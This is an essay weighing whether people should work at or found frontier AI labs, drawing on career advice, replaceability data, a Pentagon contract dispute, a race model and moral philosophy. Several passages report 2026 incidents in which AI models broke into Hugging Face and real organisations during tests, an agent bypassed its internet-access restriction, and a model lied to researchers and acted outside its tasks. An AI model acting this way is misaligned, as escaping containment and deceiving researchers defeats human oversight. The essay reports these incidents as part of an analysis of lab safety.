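80,000 Hours has become more cautious about frontier labs. In 2023 it wrote in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* that "many roles" at these labs had high potential to reduce risk. When it substantially revised the advice in August 2024, it changed this to "some roles". By then, the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman had worried it, as had the departure of several senior safety staff, who complained of too little support.

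80,000 Hours' revised advice recommends considering safety research, information security and some policy jobs, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It recommends avoiding most other jobs, including building larger models, marketing and fundraising, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership. It tells applicants who say someone else would do the harm anyway that being chosen by a lab is evidence they would do the work better, which is bad if the work is harmful. It adds that common-sense morality gives them a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would.

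The organisation has a conflict of interest. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too. Even so, the organisation's advice is more critical of most lab jobs than one would expect if these ties had influenced it.

Todd still called the question complicated in 2026. He also warned people to question their motives when they conclude that the most useful thing they can do is work for a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well.

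### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he studied the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution. In explaining the move publicly, he strongly criticized the company.

Carlsmith wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought that no developer, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. The most promising plan he knew of amounted to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He did not think the medical and economic benefits justified the risk. The only viable justification he saw for building superintelligence was that someone else may build it otherwise.

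He also wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He therefore accepts the objection's first premise, about risk without consent, and much of the moral complaint behind it.

The possibility that someone else would build frontier AI anyway is a reason for a careful company to exist, but it doesn't settle whether Carlsmith should work there. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

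He does not rest his decision on that judgement, however, because he thinks a particular person may still do good by working at Anthropic even if the company does net harm. He concedes that someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, by default, to make it better at doing harm, but he thinks a person whose own work does enough good can outweigh this. One example he gives is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who seems to him right to be at Anthropic.

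This is a sound point about consequences. In the table above, the researcher reduces risk whether or not the rest of the lab increases it. But the argument would not help a pretraining engineer, even one who agreed with Carlsmith about everything else. Carlsmith believes his background makes him unusually suited to writing a constitution for an AI. Because he expects that work to help, his case is stronger the harder he is to replace, while the engineer's case depends on her being easy to replace.

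Carlsmith acknowledges several weak points in his own case. The main danger may come from AI systems that disobey their constitution, in which case a better constitution would not help much. Anthropic may also already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety, and he would be adding to that concentration. He says little about why taking part would be morally permissible as well as useful, beyond reporting a fairly strong intuition that it is, at least for some people he knows. Someone who thinks employees share responsibility for whatever their company does will want a fuller argument, because that responsibility may not depend on how much difference each employee makes.

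### Whether insiders keep their influence

Critics say that a lab changes the people who join in order to change it. It pays them well, surrounds them with colleagues who believe in the company, and gives them reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. A public outcry ended the practice. High pay can also make it hard to leave, especially when a company gives out its shares gradually to those who stay.

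Carlsmith took these dangers seriously. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and that he could publish anything else if he made clear he was speaking for himself. He decided to accept shares for the time being, while trying to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. The shares give him a conflict of interest if he ever has to judge whether Anthropic should stop. He might not notice its effect on him, since people are often bad at seeing what influences them.

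Todd is sceptical that most people can do this for long. He said in the 2026 interview that people become more like their colleagues, and that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to last only a couple of years. He also said that almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about safety has left. These employees seem to have kept their beliefs but lost, or given up, their influence, since people whom OpenAI had won over would have had no reason to leave. That would be a slightly different problem from the one the critics describe.

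A decent reply is that labs do not silence everyone, and a few people may be enough to make a difference. Hubinger and Marks, for example, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Todd discussed the idea that even ten safety-minded people inside a reckless company could do a lot of good, because nobody there has yet taken the easy opportunities to make its models safer. They could also raise the alarm if something went badly wrong. On this view, an insider is most valuable at the least careful labs, but someone with Coxon's views would also find it hardest to stay there.

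Karnofsky is more optimistic about Anthropic. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible, but that Anthropic was managing to compete while putting safety first. He also thinks people inside frontier companies can have kinds of impact that outsiders cannot.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives examples of employees using their position, such as current OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in return. Its other examples from OpenAI are Jade Leung, who left and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left and founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. What they learned at OpenAI presumably helped, but if people have most of their influence after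 leaving, they have reason to plan a short stay and to avoid agreements that limit what they can say afterwards.

As precautions, Todd suggests that employees have friends who will tell them when their standards are slipping, and that they write down in advance what would make them leave. MacAskill similarly proposed that people who take lucrative jobs to give the money away should announce their plans widely, so that it would be embarrassing to abandon them. A promise to leave "if things get bad" is too easy to reinterpret, so someone joining a lab to make it safer would do better to name an event that outsiders can see, such as the company releasing a model that failed the company's own safety tests.

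### Whether safety work can do harm

An insider might keep her values and her influence and still make things worse, because safety research can speed up AI development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to control AI models, but it also made the models much more useful, which attracted customers and investment.

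80,000 Hours accepts that this method arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. Suppose, in the worked example, that this kind of safety research also adds 4 units of risk by speeding up AI, whoever does it. The careful researcher then removes a net 6 units instead of 10, and the second choice removes 2 instead of 6. Allowing for the 60% chance of replacement, she still removes 4.8 units by taking the job.

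A further reply is that some safety work is less replaceable than the product improvements it leads to. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to make models follow instructions, so they would probably have found a way to do it without the safety researchers. They have less commercial reason to check whether a model is hiding its real aims, so a researcher who works on this might be doing something that wouldn't get done without her. If her work also makes products a little better, the company might well have found that improvement anyway. By the same reasoning, safety researchers make less difference when product teams would gladly pay for their work, because much of its benefit would have come without them.

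None of these replies will persuade someone who thinks alignment research has no chance of working. For them, the 10 units in the example are zero, which leaves only the harm from speeding up AI. Todd believes much of the disagreement over lab jobs comes from this kind of pessimism. People who think catastrophe is very likely and alignment research cannot prevent it see an indefinite pause as the only option, while people who think humanity will probably avoid catastrophe are much keener on working inside the labs.

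Safety work that succeeds for a while might also make the eventual failure worse. If researchers fix the small faults that would have caused an early, limited disaster, governments and the public may see nothing alarming while companies build much stronger models. The first serious failure could then come when nobody can contain it.

An example with made-up numbers shows when this would matter. Suppose that without the safety work there is a 40% chance of a limited disaster, which would frighten governments into acting and cut the later risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. The overall risk of extinction is then 8%. If the safety work halves the chance of the limited disaster and does nothing else, the overall risk rises to 9%. But if it also makes later models safer, so that the later risk falls from 10% to 8% without the disaster and from 5% to 4% with it, the overall risk drops to 7.2%. Safety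 work can therefore do harm if it only hides faults, but it probably does good if it still protects people when models become stronger.

The argument also assumes that people learn from limited disasters. Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between labs more realistic, which gives this assumption some support. But limited disasters hurt people, so it would hardly be cautious to let one happen for the sake of the lesson. Safety researchers can give the same warning harmlessly by testing models for dangerous behaviour and publishing what they find. Some can do that at METR or a government institute, but a researcher who needs early access to unreleased models may have to work for the company building them.

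## Evidence on what happens when a lab holds back

Founders and employees who say that someone else would do the work anyway are making a claim that can't be tested directly, because nobody can rerun the years since 2021 without Anthropic and see how fast AI develops. There is indirect evidence, which is easier to weigh if the claim is split into three questions: whether the same capability would have arrived about as soon, whether whoever supplied it would have been less careful, and whether one lab's restraint or presence changes what the other labs do. The answers could support different conclusions. If rivals caught up quickly and were just as careful, a lab's absence would hardly matter. If they were slow and reckless, its absence would delay the capability but make the eventual outcome worse.

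### Would the same capability arrive about as soon?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The longest lead since then has been 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The median lead up to June 2026 was about seven weeks.

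Epoch AI's seven-week figure understates how long a lab stays in front, because it measures how long a model leads, and labs often replace their own leading models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row. According to Epoch AI's list of leading models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from OpenAI in March 2025. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The reply is about how easily a lab can be replaced, so these figures support it less than they seem to.

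It also helps to know how far behind the followers are. Many release open-weight models, which anyone can download, whereas closed models stay on their developers' computers. Epoch AI has compared open-weight and closed models on its overall index, and its *Open-weight models* gives newer figures for particular skills. Epoch AI has made the same comparison between Chinese and American models.

| Comparison | Lag |
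|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, overall score, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Best open-weight model behind closed ones, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, overall score, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

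The four-month figure counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer clearly better. The stricter test requires the open-weight model to score higher. Closed models lead by 8 points on average, which is nearly seven months of progress, since the best score has lately risen by 14 points a year. Open-weight models therefore seem to take a little longer than four months to catch up. Even the longer estimates may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs sometimes don't release their best models.

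Roughly half a year after a leading lab releases a model, anyone will probably be able to download a similar one. But this describes what happens when the leading labs go first.

Followers have an easier job than leaders. A student who hears that a maths problem has a short solution will spend the evening looking for it, while a student who doesn't know this may give up after an hour. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Other developers then knew that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the first really capable open-weight reasoning model four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

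DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI did. Short lags like this show how long copying takes, but to assess the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, we need to know how long another lab would have taken to develop the first such model. Without OpenAI, Google might have released one in October 2024, or nobody might have until 2027, and the four-month lag is consistent with both.

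The difference could be substantial. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the step had come six months later, the best score would have risen by 3 points in those six months instead of 7. The world would then be 4 points behind, which is between three and four months of progress at the faster pace. If the step had come two years later, the world would be 16 points behind, or nearly 14 months. (Both sums assume that progress would have been just as fast once somebody had taken the step.)

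Copying an advance isn't always quick. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models had still not matched o1's advance on the WeirdML benchmark after 11 months. They have since gone well past o1 on Epoch AI's index, so the gap was temporary.

The claim that someone else would have done it anyway is therefore more plausible for a lab in the middle of the pack than for one at the front. If the fifth-best lab had never existed, the best models probably wouldn't have come much later. Anthropic can't easily make this claim, because it has sometimes been the leader. It ended GPT-4's long run at the top, and later in 2024 its Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days. Nobody knows how long those advances would have taken without Anthropic, partly because its rivals may have hurried out their own models in response. A lab that goes first can speed up the race by showing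 that something works and by frightening its competitors, and lead times don't measure either effect.

### Are the substitutes less careful?

One of the closest things to a direct test of what happens when a lab refuses came in February 2026. Anthropic turned down terms that the US Department of War wanted, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department a day later.

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But it would not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

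Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department also forbade contractors to use them in work for the department. President Trump had gone further and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

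OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of 27 February. It accepted wording that let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic had refused to allow. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns about mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its contract dealt with them mainly by referring to existing law and policy, and OpenAI kept control of its own technical safeguards. Critics inside and outside the company thought these protections were too weak, and some staff left over military contracts. Within days, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

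The replacement was a little less careful than the original, at least in its written terms. A limit that refers to existing law weakens if Congress or the department changes the rules, while Anthropic's limits would have applied whatever the law allowed. So a defender of the reply can say that Anthropic lost a contract by refusing, and the department still got a frontier model, from a supplier that asked for weaker limits.

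But perhaps OpenAI asked for as much as it did only because Anthropic had refused. The dispute made surveillance and autonomous weapons a public issue the same week OpenAI was negotiating. If Anthropic had quietly accepted "any lawful use", OpenAI might have signed the same clause without any of its additions. Or it might have insisted on them anyway. We can't tell which, because we only know what OpenAI did after a public refusal.

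The courts are still considering Anthropic's punishment. Hegseth had made the supply chain designation under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one of them was "illegal and baseless", and that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic won on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

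The other law gives the department more discretion. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even with good motives. The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might fail when needed. They also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who warned that contractors would now have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label.

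The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

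Anthropic lost one customer, though a very powerful one, and its business has survived comfortably and remains at the frontier. This is some evidence against the idea that a lab must accept whatever its rivals would accept in order to stay competitive.

How a lab behaves towards the Pentagon is only weak evidence of how it would behave with a model that might escape human control. A company could have excellent views on surveillance and poor security, or the reverse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, provides a broader comparison by asking a panel of experts to grade the labs' safety practices. In its summer 2025 index, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI got Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. In the winter edition, OpenAI and Anthropic both got a C+. No company got better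 than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

If these grades are roughly right, it matters a lot which lab would take Anthropic's place. The difference in practice is clear if Anthropic keeps DeepSeek or Meta from the lead, but much smaller if it mainly displaces OpenAI or Google DeepMind. However, the grades don't measure how likely each lab is to cause a disaster, so a lab could earn a C+ for its published policy and still have a very dangerous model. The graders also have to rely largely on what companies choose to reveal.

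The incidents of 2026 also make the careful labs look less exceptional. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July also broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release played the main part, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. These break-ins may well have been less severe than the attack on Hugging Face, as Amodei says, but Anthropic, the lab with the best safety grade, still failed to keep its models inside their tests.

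The number of incidents a lab has disclosed is a poor measure of how careful it is, because a lab that runs more dangerous tests will have more accidents, and a lab that searches its records will find more of them. If xAI or DeepSeek has disclosed no break-in, its models may have behaved well, or nobody there may have looked. The incidents show that a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still make serious mistakes. But nobody can tell from them how many break-ins there would have been if Anthropic had never existed and its safety staff had worked at OpenAI instead.

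### Does one lab's restraint change the others?

In 2022 Anthropic decided not to release the first version of Claude, which it had trained by that spring. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March.

Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and within months OpenAI had released a similar product without a public Claude to copy. The case is therefore better evidence that somebody else would have taken the step than the lag data is. The evidence is imperfect because Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and both companies were using many of the same methods, so their work wasn't fully independent.

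Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back may still have delayed a scramble among technology companies. ChatGPT set off that scramble, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. If Claude had come out in spring 2022 and had the same effect, the scramble would have started about half a year earlier. But Anthropic was small and little known in 2022, and an early Claude might have attracted hardly any attention. The case establishes only that Anthropic's restraint didn't stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's release changed what other companies did.

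Amodei's Race to the Top depends on a different effect, in which rivals copy a lab's good practices. The spread of safety frameworks looks like the best example. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. That month 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks too.

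The order of events fits Amodei's account, but it also fits others. METR, which doesn't build frontier models, had been promoting the same idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Without Anthropic, both would still have existed, and ChatGPT would still have alarmed the public. The frameworks might have come a few months later, or governments might have found it harder to ask for something no company had yet done.

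Copying a framework is also easier than keeping to it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development, based on similar reasoning. Both companies had written the replaceability argument into their safety policies. So labs do influence each other, but that influence can make them less careful as well as more careful.

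#### The pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed some of its most advanced work and, for two weeks, stopped one kind of training on models it meant to release. It used the time to improve security and monitoring. GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on a range of tests, though not all. Standart reports that OpenAI said it was ready to slow down again if it couldn't ensure enough control.

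OpenAI evidently kept its place at the front despite a two-week pause, as one would expect if a typical model leads for seven weeks and open-weight rivals need months to catch up. We can infer little from this about a year-long pause. It is also an imperfect test of whether rivals exploit a pause, because Anthropic was dealing with its own incidents and said at the end of August that it had suspended some riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies had been badly frightened by incidents of their own, so neither was necessarily following the other's example.

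In late September OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a restriction on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

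OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, even though it expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. This counts against the view that competition leaves a lab no choice. It also counts against defending Anthropic by pointing to OpenAI's recklessness, because here the supposedly less careful company was careful. But businesses don't want to buy a model that lies to them and opens apps without permission, so OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons to hold it back. We would learn more from how a lab handles a dangerous model that customers would love.

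Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after the news that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Google must have spent months preparing the model and would presumably have announced it that week anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that restraint achieves nothing. It is much too early to tell whether Google, Anthropic or xAI will change the date or safeguards of a later model because of OpenAI's decision. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of GPT-6.1 Astra will be in the company's next model either. If much of it is, OpenAI will have delayed the capability by only a few months.

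#### When restraint is expensive

Other labs also learn from what happens to a company that holds back. In October, seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the label on Anthropic could discourage other developers from setting limits on their products. They argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may bring the same punishment, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

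The officials were supporting Anthropic's side of the case, so they had reason to stress the danger, but their reasoning is still plausible. Rivals that watch Anthropic lose its Pentagon business may decide to train fewer refusals into their models. If Anthropic prospers anyway, they may decide that refusals won't hurt their business much. The officials also noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which has advanced cyber capabilities. If no other lab can supply an equally good model, the department can't replace Anthropic as easily as the reply implies, and Anthropic has some bargaining power when it refuses.

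### What more competitors do to the risk

No real case shows how the same race would have gone without one of its competitors. A model allows that comparison, but its results depend on the assumptions built into it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

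The rules are as follows.

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
- That AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

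The variable *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by skimping.

Take the simplest case, in which no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. On the other hand, it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal:

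*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, it is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Each new team makes every other team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking risks.

The effect depends on what the teams know. The table applies the paper's formulas with *e* at 0.5.

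| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In the model, more teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then have a reason to cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Frontier labs probably know more about each other's capabilities than this, because they publish test scores and can try each other's products. The model implies that this openness makes the race more dangerous, since a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts more corners.

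Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and to trust each other more. But the teams in their model differ only in capability, which is drawn at random, so the model can't directly represent a lab that is more careful than the rest, as Anthropic claims to be. Changing the model's rules would make it possible to add such a lab.

In the earlier case of two teams, where neither knows its own or the other's capability and *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. If a third team joins that always chooses complete safety, and the other two carry on as before, the risk falls to 48%. The careful team wins only about 4% of the time because it has given up so much speed. If the other two adjust to the newcomer, they cut their own safety slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.48, and the risk returns to just under 50%, so the careful team has barely reduced it. If the third team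 instead behaves like the other two, the risk rises to 67%.

Founding a lab is a bad bet on these figures, because an exceptionally careful founder could gain almost nothing and a normal one could lose 17 points. The lab-level risk formula supported a similar warning about labs that seldom lead, but it held rivals' behaviour fixed unless the founder added an allowance for it. Here, the rivals' response to the new lab is already included.

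Anthropic's defenders should reject some of the model's rules. Under those rules, being safer always means being slower, whereas OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that an unsafe AI model may also be unfit to sell. A lab that solves such a problem first could be both safer and faster. The model also doesn't let one team teach another a safety technique, as the Race to the Top requires, and it doesn't include dates, so a new team can't bring the danger forward or give the world time to prepare. A founder who relies on these omissions still has to show that their effects are large. One framework that rivals copied and then weakened, and one embedded-evaluator commitment that OpenAI matched, are fairly weak evidence that these effects offset the 17 points, even if the real number is much smaller.

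## Whether one may impose a risk that others would impose anyway

Suppose a lab's rivals would run a 30% risk of killing everyone without it, and the total risk would fall to 27% if it joined them. The evidence doesn't establish that any actual lab reduces the risk in this way. But anyone who accepts the objection's second premise thinks the lab should stay out even if joining would lower the total risk, because it would be putting people's lives at serious risk without their consent. It is simplest to assess this claim by treating the lab as a single agent and leaving aside how much responsibility each employee shares.

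### Murdering Bob and operating on a patient

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* on LessWrong, Samin urged Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics and denied that getting their company to the frontier does more good than harm. In the replies, two people whom the other participants call Ben and Neel argued at length. Neel strongly favoured judging actions by their consequences, above all when extinction is at stake, so he thought people should do whatever makes extinction less likely. Ben agreed that consequences are what matter in the end, but he thought people get better results by ruling out certain actions entirely, because they can't foresee all the consequences of what they do.

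Ben gave the example of an assassin who is going to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other yourself. If you do, one person dies instead of two, but Ben thinks a court should still convict you of murder. He put racing to build an "extinction machine" in the same category.

Neel argued that building AGI differs crucially from killing someone, because a person you don't kill normally stays alive, but if you don't build AGI, somebody else may build it and everyone may die anyway. Ben answered that if several people are planning to murder Bob, it is still wrong for you to murder him, even by a method slightly less likely to work.

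Bob gains nothing from your attempt, though, because the other murderers are still coming. In a fairer example, he would benefit. Suppose that if you take one shot at Bob from a long way off, some of the others will go home, and his overall chance of dying will fall from 30% to 27%. Bob would then have a reason to ask you to shoot, though you might still be wrong to do it.

Neel's own example was a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness even though it might kill him. He thought the word "murder" was misleading, since Anthropic doesn't intend anyone to die. Ben replied that a surgeon may not operate on people without their consent, and that if she did and the patient died, his family could sue her.

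Doctors may operate on unconscious accident victims without asking, because the patients can't answer and almost anyone in their position would say yes. But a lab could at least try to find out what the people it endangers want. The surgeon also played no part in causing the patient's injuries, whereas each lab adds to the competition that makes the others hurry.

Neel then pointed out that ordinary morality already makes exceptions to the rule against killing, for instance when soldiers fight an aggressor. He proposed another exception, that if a disaster may well happen anyway, people who believe they can make it less likely, even after allowing for their own overconfidence, may do things that add to the danger in other ways. He also doubted that ordinary rules are reliable here, because those rules developed before anyone had to deal with doomsday machines. Ben thought people can recognise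 wrongdoing in new situations perfectly well, and that a rule against building a doomsday machine is not unusual.

They tested the exception on the case of a country where two political groups each want to wipe out the other. Neel would be comfortable with someone founding a third party there, even if its supporters had ugly aims too. Ben thought that having wiser leaders would not make it right to found a third party that seeks genocide. They may have disagreed less than they thought, because the answer depends so much on what the party does. If it wins over extremists and then restrains them, it prevents killing without doing any. A frontier lab is different because it has to build the dangerous technology itself to gain influence.

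Nuclear weapons looked like a more promising example for Neel. He favours mutual disarmament but doesn't want any country to disarm alone, even though keeping the weapons risks a nuclear winter. Ben wasn't sure what he would propose, but thought it plausible that a country should disarm alone if nuclear winter really threatened humanity's survival. At the very least, he said, it should campaign openly for everyone to disarm.

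Nuclear deterrence is a weaker precedent than it seems. A country's missiles can protect it without being fired, because its rivals fear them. A lab's model doesn't stop a rival from training another one, and the danger comes from building and running the model. Another participant argued that two countries with nuclear weapons both want to avoid using them, while labs have an economic incentive to keep making their models more powerful.

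Neel also mentioned Covid-19. Governments used vaccines and antivirals widely, which may have made resistant strains more likely to spread, but he thought this use clearly did more good than harm. Unlike labs, governments answer to voters, but he noted that vaccine manufacturers weren't elected either. However, regulators had examined the manufacturers' vaccines and could have refused them.

Ben also attacked the idea that somebody will inevitably build AGI. He compared people who believe this to a general who says that war is inevitable and so never takes responsibility for starting one. He said countries could prevent AGI from being built by banning large training runs. Neel replied that his argument needs only a realistic chance that others would go ahead, not a certainty, and he is right about that.

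But he also assumed that the other labs would carry on much as before if Anthropic stopped. Ben expected that a multibillion-dollar company closing for fear of causing extinction would shock the public and frighten staff at its competitors. Suppose that nobody would otherwise halt AI development, and that such a closure created a 10% chance of a worldwide halt that removed the danger. The risk would then fall from 30% to 27%, the same reduction the lab achieves by competing. Ten per cent may be far too hopeful, but a lab that compares competing only with leaving quietly overlooks the option of closing publicly and saying why.

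### Applying a rule against killing to a chance of killing

A rule against killing is easiest to apply when an act is certain to kill someone, and a frontier lab may well kill nobody. The blogger Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can hardly object to AI for risking lives without hypocrisy, since they risk other people's lives whenever they drive to work. He is right that nobody can live by a rule against imposing any risk of death. But one drive to work probably has well under a one in a million chance of killing someone, and a person can consistently accept that risk while refusing to accept a one in twenty chance.

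Philosophers have found it hard to turn this reply into a rule. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers absolutists, who think that certain acts are wrong no matter how much good they do. An absolutist who forbids every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person forbids nearly everything, but if she forbids only acts that are certain to kill, her rule will almost never apply, and every AI lab can ignore it. The obvious compromise is a risk limit, above which an act is wrong whatever its benefits.

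The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that any particular limit on risk looks arbitrary, because it is hard to say why it should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. This matters less for frontier AI than for most things. Few people would let a company run a 5% risk of killing one bystander, so a lab that runs a 5% risk of killing everyone exceeds any plausible limit.

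Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a more serious difficulty in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are heading down different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe you may shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but never one who doesn't know he is doing it. Suppose your limit is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot each skier on his own, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 11.6%, so it seems that you may not shoot both.

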